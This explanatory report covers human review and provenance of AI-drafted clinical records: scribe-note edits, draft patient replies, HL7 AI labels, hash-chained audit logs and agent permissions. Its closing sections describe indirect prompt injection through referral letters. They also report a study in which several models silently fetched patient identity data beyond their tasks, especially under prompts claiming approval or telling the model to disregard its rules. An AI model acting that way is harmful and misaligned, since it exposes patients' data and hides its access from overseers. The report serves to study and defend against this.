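Review raised the share of error-free replies from 98% to between 98.5% and 98.7%. A hospital that checked a sample of its signed replies would find nearly all of them correct and might credit its doctors' care, although most of that accuracy came from the model. To measure the effect of review, the hospital would also need to know how many errors the drafts contained.

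Measured error rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. In one study that Hu and colleagues include, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of AI-drafted replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers missed the same share of these dangerous replies, between 45 and 53 would pass review for every 1,000 drafts. The study used GPT-4, and newer models may do considerably better.

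### What doctors change in scribe notes

Clinicians using ambient scribes at the University of California, Irvine, edited most AI-assisted notes before signing them (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of draft notes at the same institution with the final versions. The final notes contained 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer clinical ones, which suggests that clinicians cut a lot from the drafts.

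Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 175 made moderate changes, 28 made very large ones, and four changed no terminology in any section. Those four may still have corrected numbers or names, which this measure would not detect, so the result does not prove that they signed without reading. But the hospital has reason to ask them how they check their notes.

Many edits concerned facts that could affect treatment. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medicines. One edit changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. But the researchers selected only edited notes and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, so the edits may have removed nearly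 all the errors or only the obvious ones.

Interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine explain some of the changes. According to Guo and colleagues, one draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. But the clinicians also edited for billing, insurers' criteria and legal protection. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, in case the patient turned out to have it.

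A larger sample shows the same caution. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 62,811 draft and final sections. Clinicians' rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The measure is crude, because the word list also counts "or" and "if" as signs of uncertainty, but the shift towards less certainty fits the clinicians' complaint that AI drafts state guesses as facts. A doctor who changes "due to" to "likely due to" must have read that sentence, but may still have missed an error elsewhere in the draft, such as a wrong dose.

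A pilot at the University of California, Davis, measured both errors and edits, though mostly in different notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, with these results:

| Finding | Share of rated drafts |
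|---|---|
| No quality concerns | 68% |
| Something important left out | 18% |
| Something invented | 11.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| An error posing a serious risk if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

According to the vendor's figures for 960 notes, physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. They may still have read the unedited notes, since about two thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction.

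If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the rated drafts (5.3%), about eight of those notes would have entered the record with a serious error (143 × 0.053 ≈ 7.6). The true number may be lower, because physicians have less reason to edit a good draft. It may also be higher, because the physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, and the 5.3% excludes any errors they failed to notice.

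Omissions are particularly easy to miss because, as the review *For the record* points out, a reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions made up about three quarters of all errors. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of none across 248 notes, which suggests that they spent most of their effort on such gaps.

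Unlike the physicians in the message simulation, scribe users were present at the consultation and can compare the note with what they remember. A doctor answering a portal message must look in the patient's record instead. This may explain part of the difference between the simulation's poor results and the frequent editing at Irvine. The rest of the difference may not be real, because the Irvine researchers counted edits without knowing how many errors there were.

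Human review can work very well. *For the record* cites a finding that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those reviewers had more reason to expect mistakes than reviewers of a fluent AI draft do. Kuhn warns that a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny it needs.

### How far a draft is from the doctor's own reply

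*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth analysis by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), estimated how much of an AI draft a doctor would want to change. The researchers drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff at a rural health system, and used most of them to train models. They tested the models on smaller sets of messages by comparing each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently.

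Their score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of her own reply that the draft already covers. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. To get the reply she would have written herself, a doctor would have had to delete 80% of the draft and write 57% of the reply. The model's overall score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

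A draft can score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. Competent doctors apparently answer the same message quite differently. The amount of editing is therefore also a poor test of whether a doctor checked the draft, because she might rewrite a correct draft to suit her taste and barely change a dangerous one that reads like her own writing.

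More worryingly, models without special training or prompting tended to draft an answer when a doctor would first have asked a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of these models' drafts included such questions. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of the drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence in such a draft may be reasonable, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would approve it.

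The researchers compared texts to estimate how much doctors would edit the AI drafts. The hospital network does not allow the models to be used for live messages, although the university's announcement gives the impression that doctors were editing drafts in a working portal. The results show how often a draft departs from what a doctor would write, but not whether she would notice or care. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when doctors change less than 30% of the content. The study's estimate was about 75%, and at that level a doctor could save effort only by accepting much that she would not have written.

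### Cigna's signed denials

Doctors can also sign in large batches without reviewing each case. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims whose combination of procedure and diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to the report, which drew on internal documents and former employees, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

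Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures, and used simple sorting, not AI. It also said the system did not deny anyone care, because it reviewed claims only after treatment. This last point addresses the fear that patients went untreated, but not the objection that a patient might have to pay for a test because a doctor had supposedly judged it unnecessary.

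The doctors who signed Cigna's denials were licensed and had the company's permission to sign, and nobody suggested that an outsider had used their accounts, so authentication and authorisation could both have worked perfectly. Individual review is implausible because the average time per claim was 1.2 seconds, too short to open and consider a patient's file. Cigna could argue that a doctor had approved the rule and did not need to apply it afresh to every claim. In that case, an accurate record would be one signature on the rule, with a date and a reason, rather than 300,000 signatures on individual denials.

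### Remedies and how to test them

A draft is quicker to check when each statement links to its source. Some scribes, including Abridge, which Irvine uses, let a clinician select a sentence and see the part of the conversation it came from. If the note says 500 mg, she can confirm the dose in seconds instead of relying on memory. But a symptom omitted from the draft has no link, and a link helps only if she opens it. None of the editing studies above compared notes with and without links, so they don't measure the benefit.

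Software could also make the clinician do something before she signs, such as type in the dose herself. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested such designs in a non-medical experiment in 2021. They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced blind acceptance more than explaining the suggestion did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst.

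A hospital would have to choose carefully what the software requires a doctor to do. If any edit were enough, a hurried doctor could just change the greeting. In the message simulation, several physicians edited each wrong draft but left the error in. A requirement to enter the dose or the likely diagnosis would be harder to meet without thinking. The locked unaided readings in CHAIMELEON are the strictest form of this idea, but they would take too long for every portal message.

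The most direct way to measure how many errors a doctor catches is to plant some in the drafts she reviews. Airport security systems already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A hospital could occasionally insert a wrong draft into a doctor's queue and, if she approved it, stop it before it reached a patient. She would also see errors more often, which might keep her alert.

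Reliable figures for one doctor would take a long time. To estimate a miss rate to within ten percentage points either way, the usual formula calls for up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

planted errors. At one a week, that is nearly two years. A department of 20 doctors could reach the same number in about five weeks by pooling its results, but would then know only its average. The method also carries a risk of its own, because a fault in the software that holds back the planted drafts could send a deliberately wrong reply to a real patient.

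Hospitals can measure viewing time from existing logs, but logged times can include interruptions, so they are useful mainly when they are very short. In the emergency department study, researchers estimated that reading all 248 AI drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, so a doctor who signs such a draft after three seconds has not read all of it.

How a study defines viewing time also matters. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments. They measured editing time from the clinician's first keystroke or cursor placement until she signed, excluding pauses of more than a minute. By this measure, clinicians spent about as long on AI-assisted notes as on their ordinary ones, with a median difference of ten seconds.

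Editing time is a reasonable measure of workload, but it would be a poor way to find unread notes. It doesn't count the time a clinician spends carefully reading a draft if they then sign it without clicking in the text. The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, which they considered implausible, but a safety audit should examine those notes first.

Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of notes that clinicians leave unedited as an early sign of declining attention. This takes little work once the vendor supplies the data. But if the share rises from 15% to 40%, either the doctors have stopped reading the drafts or the drafts have improved. Planting errors in some drafts, or having a second doctor check some unedited notes, would help a hospital tell which.

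### Three laws that call for human review

Lawmakers have begun to require human involvement in some medical uses of AI, though the laws impose different duties on different people. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Texas's SB 1188 in September 2025.

| Law | Whom the duty binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
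| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers that use software to review whether care is necessary | A licensed professional, competent in the clinical issues, who decides on medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Review of all records created with AI, to standards set by the Texas Medical Board, and disclosure of the AI to patients |

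Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. It is the only one of the three to name automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. A hospital could comply by having a trained radiologist who can overrule the software, even if she rarely does.

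How the EU AI Act applies to a medical product depends largely on the product's legal category. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside that group, although its errors can end up in a prescription. The duties for high-risk medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

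California's law is narrower but requires more of the reviewer. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the professional who decides must consider the individual patient. An average review time of 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence of a violation. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by describing its system as simple sorting. The law does not stop software from approving care without a doctor, and states generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

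The Texas law comes closest to the everyday work of Dr Rao and Dr Lind, because it makes the clinician who uses the tool responsible for review. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation. The statute sets no minimum reading time and does not require hospitals to test how many errors their reviewers catch. A doctor who signed an AI draft without opening it would clearly break the rule. But if one of the simulation's physicians had read the ketoacidosis draft, softened its greeting and signed it, she could plausibly say she had reviewed it, and the log would support her claim.

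## 2024–2026: recording what AI wrote and who verified it

An ordinary audit log would support that physician because it records so little. It might show that her account opened the message at 10:14 and sent a reply at 10:15. It often doesn't show which model wrote the draft, what information the model received, or which words she changed. If the hospital learns a month later that one version of the model gave bad advice on ketoacidosis, it can use the log to find every reply its doctors sent, but not to tell which replies began as that model's drafts.

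A provenance record lists who or what produced an entry, the inputs used, and who verified it. HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, is writing a guide to such records for entries involving AI.

### A label for every entry, a fuller record for some

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out two levels of detail for recording AI's influence. The first is a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which software that follows the guide must put on every FHIR resource that AI has influenced. The label goes in the `meta.security` field, which is in the same place in every resource, so a program can find it the same way in a prescription as in a blood test.

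If AI wrote only part of a resource, the whole resource still gets the label, but the software can also mark the parts that AI wrote. In one of HL7's examples, AI supplied only the conclusion of a diagnostic report. If the conclusion is marked, a program that avoids AI content could ignore it and still use the measurements.

The label does not indicate how much the AI did, which model it was, or whether a clinician reviewed the output. HL7's July 2026 draft had extra codes for some of this context, but the group later removed them as experimental. A program that checks for drug interactions and excludes all labelled data would therefore also exclude results that a doctor had verified. HL7 also defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. In a hospital where ambient scribes draft most notes, most would carry the label, which would make it less useful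 to readers.

The second level is the provenance record. It links the finished entry to the AI system that wrote it, the person who verified it, the time, and the inputs, including the prompt (the instructions and data given to the model). It can also link to a model card, a document that describes the model, such as its maker and training data. HL7 supports two existing model card formats and does not favour either. Because a model card describes the model in general, it can include known weaknesses, such as poor reading of scanned documents, but not a specific error in reading one patient's document.

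Prompts can contain sensitive patient data, so provenance records need their own access limits. Anderson's 1996 rule on copying between records applies here. If a prompt included a restricted psychiatric note, a nurse who is allowed to open the resulting summary should not be able to read that note in the stored prompt.

HL7 requires the label but leaves provenance records optional. It warns that programs should not take a missing record to mean that no AI was involved.

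### One blood test, three records

In one of HL7's examples, an AI system reads a PDF of a laboratory result for a fictitious patient, Alton Walsh, and creates a FHIR entry with an HbA1c of 9.4%. The reference range is 4.0% to 6.0%. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, so this value suggests poorly controlled diabetes.

HL7's list of examples describes the blood test result as "verified by a human", but the sample provenance record in HL7's *FHIR IG analytics* names only the AI author and the source PDF. It also dates the AI's work to October 2023, more than 16 months before the blood test. Another HL7 sample, for a blood culture, names a human verifier but gives a recording date almost a year before the AI did the work. These errors are harmless in sample data, but they show that a provenance record can be correctly structured and still contain wrong information.

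Suppose Mr Walsh brings his PDF to the emergency department, where Dr Lind checks the AI's reading and saves it. The hospital's systems could then hold three records of what happened. HL7's guide does not define the audit event, so the last row shows one reasonable design.

| Record | Contents | What it supports | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | `AIAST` on the result | The hospital's software declared that AI was involved | Which model it was, or that anyone checked the result |
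| Provenance record | Author: extraction model, version 2.1. Source: the laboratory's PDF. Verifier: Dr Lind | Which model and document the result came from, and who accepted it | That Dr Lind compared the result with the PDF |
| Audit event | 09:04, Dr Lind's account, laboratory result created, workstation 12 | Her account saved the result at that time | That she was the person using the account |

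The link to the source may be the most useful item in the table. If the AI had misread 9.4% as 4.9% and Dr Lind had missed it, the next doctor could open the PDF and find the error. Without the link, that doctor would see only a normal result with a colleague's name on it. HL7's sample result also has the status "final", which a reader might mistake for a sign that someone had checked the AI's reading.

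None of the three records shows what Dr Lind changed. If the model had produced 4.9% and she had corrected it before saving, the records would look the same as if the model had been right. The hospital could see her correction only if it also kept the model's draft. Hospitals may prefer not to store every draft in the patient's record. In HL7's scenario of an AI-assisted appointment, only the clinician's finished report stays in that record.

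The label and the provenance record also depend on accurate and complete reporting by the software that creates them. HL7 calls them "declarative statements made by the producing system", and its guide does not cover detecting undeclared AI. If Dr Lind copied a paragraph from a chatbot on her own phone, the EHR would have no basis for labelling it. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

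Audit events and provenance records can also list different inputs and both be correct. In HL7's appointment scenario, the audit trail shows that the AI searched the patient's full medical history and includes any requests the system refused. The provenance record lists only the information the AI found relevant and used. With a language model, that shorter list is hard to trust because anything in the prompt may have influenced the answer. A list of everything the model received would be longer but easier to verify.

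### Finding everything a faulty model wrote

If the hospital discovers that version 2.1 of the extraction model sometimes misplaces decimal points, staff can search for all provenance records that name this version as author, follow the links to the results, and check each result against its PDF. They can also search by input, for example if a laboratory withdraws a faulty report or someone finds a mistake in a prompt. HL7 stresses that such a search finds entries to review and does not establish that any of them is wrong.

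The search works only if the hospital chose to keep provenance records. With labels alone, staff would have to review every entry that any AI had touched. The hospital must also register each new version of a model as a separate system. If it updates version 2.1 to 2.2 under the same identifier, the search will mix results from both.

Tools that pass data through several models are harder to trace. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) summarises a meeting where developers discussed a telephone agent that fills in a patient questionnaire. One model transcribes the call, another extracts the answers, and a third completes the form. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, thought each step needed its own provenance record. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, acknowledged that the guide does not cover such chains. If the form gives the wrong dose and there is only one record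 for the whole process, investigators cannot tell whether the error arose in transcription or in a later step.

### A draft guide with one known live user

HL7 prepared a ballot version of the guide in December 2025, and its developers planned a test event for January, according to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025). HL7's main change since then has been to make the label compulsory. The draft left it optional until at least July 2026 because labels might have adverse effects in some uses. Moehrke argued that without a compulsory label, a program would have to look for a provenance record for every entry it read.

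In November 2026 the working version was headed "STU 1", meaning a first standard for trial use, but HL7 still described it as "not an authorized publication". Vendors can build to it, but its details may change.

Only one live use is publicly known. Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, said at the August meeting that his software used the guide in two practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details before the text reaches a language model, and has the model suggest FHIR entries. After a doctor approves the entries, the software saves them with a provenance record. It did not yet add the AIAST label, so it would not have met the current requirement. Sussdorff opened a ticket during the meeting to add the label. He also plans to put an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field, which a doctor can click to see the full provenance.

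Sussdorff said that planning the change took about an hour with an AI agent, and building it took a day. If that is typical, development time is a small obstacle for a product with one supplier. A large hospital would have to persuade or require every supplier of its AI tools to record the same information.

### How a chain of codes exposes a changed entry

Provenance records and audit logs help investigators only if nobody can quietly rewrite them. An administrator with enough access might change an entry to hide a mistake. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from the data, as in a digital signature, so it no longer matches if the data changes. Each entry in the chain includes the code of the entry before it:

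code of entry 2 = hash(contents of entry 2 + code of entry 1).

The log of Mr Walsh's visit might contain three entries. The codes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's code | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, model reads HbA1c as 9.4% | None | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:04, Dr Lind verifies the result | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 09:20, Dr Lind refers Mr Walsh to the diabetes clinic | e40 | 9ab |

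Suppose somebody later changes 9.4% to 6.4% in the first entry. When an auditor recalculates that entry's code, the result is 2d8, but the second entry still contains 7c1, so the auditor knows something has changed. To hide the change, the person would have to put 2d8 into the second entry, which changes that entry's code, and then put the new code into the third. Someone who controls the whole log could do this and produce a consistent chain, but its last code would no longer be 9ab.

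Deleting the end of the chain is easier. If somebody removes the third entry, the first two still match, and neither shows that a third existed. An auditor can discover the deletion only by comparing the log with an outside record, such as a copy of the code 9ab that the hospital had sent to another organisation.

The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the hospital sent it. If the hospital sends its latest code at 09:10 and again at 10:10, somebody who deletes the third entry at 09:40 leaves a log that ends in e40, the same code that the outside organisation holds. Sending codes more often shortens the time that new entries are unprotected. Like a digital signature, the chain does not detect errors that were in the entries from the start.

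### ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Duke University that keeps a log of this kind. The system is meant for coordination tasks such as moving a patient from hospital to a nursing facility. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against the hospital's rules. The program can approve the proposal, return it for revision, or block it and refer it to a person.

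Each log entry contains hashes of the data the model received, its proposal, the checker's verdict and the resulting action. A patient's record keeps changing, so the current version may differ from what the model saw. If the hospital has kept a copy of the original data, investigators can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, but they cannot rebuild the data from the hash alone.

The system also signs each entry, so an intruder without the signing key cannot forge one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a privileged insider could still delete the latest entries, or replace both the log and the software that checks it. They therefore require the hospital to publish the latest code regularly to an outside witness, use storage that nobody can overwrite, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. They reject a blockchain, in which several organisations jointly maintain a log,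 because it would add costs within a single hospital without making the log more trustworthy.

The tests ran on a workstation with synthetic patients and old hospital records, not in live care. Adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, whether the log held 100 entries or 100,000. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second and found no errors. Speed is therefore not a reason to avoid such logs, but checking an intact chain doesn't test whether the software catches tampering.

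The researchers also tested the checker by inserting five kinds of fault into proposals, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task reported as complete. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real records. A catch counted only if the relevant check reacted to the faulty proposal and not to the original. For synthetic patients, it caught at least 99% of each of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites, because the originals already lacked required documents and the check often reacted to both versions.

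These rates probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers derived the faults from the checker's own rules. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the results do not show that the checker would let good proposals through. Three of the five authors are named as inventors on a pending patent application for the system. The researchers plan a trial at Duke that would measure delays and repeated work in live care.

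ClinGuard does not authorise any action if it cannot write to its log. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a full disk could stop every transfer to a nursing facility until somebody fixed it or staff went back to arranging transfers by telephone.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to retain any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

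These duties are less specific than HL7's provenance record. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only when the system does remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A maker of software that flags bleeds could plausibly comply with a log of scans, results and errors without Dr Rao's name. Six months is also short for medicine, because if the hospital discovered a year later that the model had missed small bleeds, it might already have deleted the logs it needed to find the affected patients.

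The duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The current dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026:

- **2 December 2027:** high-risk systems in the Act's list of stand-alone uses, such as employment and credit assessment.
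- **2 August 2028:** high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards for makers to follow. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. By 2028 the Commission may therefore have narrowed the logging duty for device makers, though it could not lower the overall level of protection.

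### What American certification no longer requires

American certification rules for electronic health record (EHR) software have required information about AI models rather than individual outputs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

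From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included the tool's developer, funder, intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. Officials call this the "AI model card" requirement, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

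ONC has abolished the requirement in a final rule announced on 26 October 2026. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) sets the main effective date as 27 December, 60 days after publication, with some changes following on 1 January. ONC wanted to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports expected savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost or whether they were worth it.

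The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, including those for multi-factor authentication and audit reports, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). HHS would then have stopped certifying that EHR software supports a second login factor while its own HIPAA proposal required hospitals to use one. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC scaled the plan back considerably. The final rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

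Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, writes that HHS kept every privacy and security criterion. A hospital should confirm this in the rule itself, since the source is an investment newsletter. One of those criteria requires certified software to be able to detect whether anyone has altered its audit log, and a hash chain is one way to do that.

Neither the EU AI Act nor American certification requires HL7's label or a provenance record for each AI output. The loss of the model card requirement will still affect hospitals that choose to keep such records, because a provenance record can link to a model card only if one exists. If a vendor declines to write one, the hospital can still record that version 2.1 read Mr Walsh's PDF and that Dr Lind verified the result, but a doctor who wants to know how often version 2.1 misreads PDFs will have no model card to consult.

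## From 2025: AI agents that use patient records

The model that read Mr Walsh's PDF received one document and produced one entry, whereas an AI agent chooses its own inputs. Given a question, it selects a software tool, runs a query, reads the result and decides what to query next. According to *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026), such agents can retrieve laboratory results, manage medication orders and update patient records. In 2025 Stanford researchers published MedAgentBench, a simulated EHR with 300 such tasks, so that developers could measure how well a model performs them.

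### When software chooses which records to open

Suppose Dr Lind wants to know whether the woman with the head bleed can safely restart her blood thinner. A conventional tool would run the same queries for every patient, perhaps for medicines, kidney function and the latest scan report. The hospital can review those queries once, before it buys the tool. An agent might run the same three queries, but it might also open the notes of an old psychiatric admission because they mention a fall, or fetch her address because it has a tool for that.

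The hospital can't approve the agent's queries in advance because nobody knows what they will be, so it has to rely on the agent's permissions. An agent with wide access can read far more records than a curious employee would.

The records can also affect what the agent does. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may mistake one for the other. If a referral letter from outside the hospital contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the agent may follow it. Attacks that exploit this are called indirect prompt injection. A login check does not prevent them, because the agent and the clinician who started it are both genuine.

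### Whose name goes in the log

A hospital can let an agent use a clinician's login, give it its own identity, or give it a temporary permission that names both the agent and the person it is working for. Here is how one query from Dr Lind's agent might appear in the audit log under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What an investigator cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | 09:10, Dr Lind, medicines list, patient 123 | Whether Dr Lind or the agent opened it |
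| Agent's own identity | 09:10, medicines agent, medicines list, patient 123 | Who asked, and why |
| Delegated permission | 09:10, medicines agent for Dr Lind, task "restart blood thinner", medicines list, patient 123 | Whether the task needed this record, or whether Dr Lind knew the agent had opened it |

Borrowing a clinician's login is the easiest option to set up, but it produces the least reliable access log. If the agent opens 60 records while Dr Lind is with a patient, the log shows her reading 60 records, as it would if a colleague had borrowed her password. A clinician who snooped could also blame the agent. If the agent malfunctions, the hospital has to suspend Dr Lind's account to stop it. Multi-factor authentication is also difficult because the agent can't provide a fingerprint, so somebody must either approve each login or leave a session open.

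An agent with its own identity is easy to recognise and switch off. But if it serves the whole hospital, it needs access to the record of every patient users might ask about. This creates a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named the "confused deputy" in 1988. Suppose a porter who isn't allowed to open a patient's record asks the agent about her. The agent is allowed to open it, so the server releases the data and the porter reads the answer. To prevent this, the agent's software has to check the porter's permissions before every query, and the record server cannot verify that it did.

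With delegated permission, the server can make that check itself. The technique already exists for ordinary software in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which a program is indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity. A delegated token can name the user as its subject and the program as the "actor". If the program passes the work to a second program, the new token can list both programs, which suits agents that call other agents.

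The hospital could then limit the token to one patient, a few types of record (using OAuth scopes) and 15 minutes. The agent would have no more access than Dr Lind, and usually much less. Somebody still has to decide which records "restart blood thinner" requires. If the hospital sets the limit too narrowly, the agent could miss a relevant medicine. If it includes the whole chart to be safe, the task limit adds little protection.

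To open a closed record with an emergency override, hospital staff must enter a reason, and they often enter a poor one. A language model can write a plausible reason for opening any record in a second, so if agents could use the override, it would stop working as a deterrent and its log would be harder to review. When an agent reaches a closed record, it makes more sense to have it stop and ask Dr Lind, and to log her answer under her name.

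### 374,000 trials with invented patients

An agent with well-limited access may still open more data than it needs. Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens with identifying data. They gave five language models the records of 100 synthetic patients and three tools. One tool returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both without names or dates. The third returned identity data such as the patient's name, address and insurance number, and was described to the models as only for tasks that explicitly required such details.

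Four of the nine tasks, such as looking up a record number, needed identity data. The other five did not: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medicines, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The results below are for these five tasks unless stated otherwise.

The researchers replaced each patient's identifiers with traceable invented values, known as canaries. If an agent fetched identity data and a canary appeared in its answer, a reader of the answer could see that it had done so. If no canary appeared, the researchers counted the trial as silent access:

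silent access rate = trials in which the agent fetched identity data but showed none of it / all trials.

They also varied the written policy and the request. The model received no policy, a plain instruction to avoid identity data unless strictly necessary, a formal institutional policy or, as a worst case, an instruction to gather everything it could. The request was either plain or added pressure, such as a claim of authority, urgency or prior approval.

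Each full set came to 22,000 trials. Three models went through it in five different wordings, and two, to save money, in only one:

22,000 × (3 × 5 + 2) = 374,000.

The table gives averages over the three policies, without the worst case. Those for GPT-5.5 follow from its results under each policy.

| Model | Fetched identity data unnecessarily | Did so silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
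| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary requests even when told to gather everything, while GPT-5.5 made them in 20.9% of those worst-case trials. The ranking is less certain than it looks because the two best models were each tested only once, with one wording, and reasoning settings differed between models. The tests took place in May and June 2026, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

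The averages also depend heavily on the mix of requests, since six of the seven kinds applied pressure. The three weaker models fetched identity data in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, and in 43% to 76% when it falsely claimed that all tool use had been approved. Clinicians probably seldom make such claims, but a vendor's template might contain a similar line, and someone trying to extract data could certainly write one.

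Stricter written policies reduced unnecessary requests. The same three models made them in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials in the worst case, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% under the formal policy. All the silent access that remained under that policy came from prompts that included an instruction to disregard the rules or a claim of approval. A written policy is an instruction to the model, and another instruction can lead the model to ignore it.

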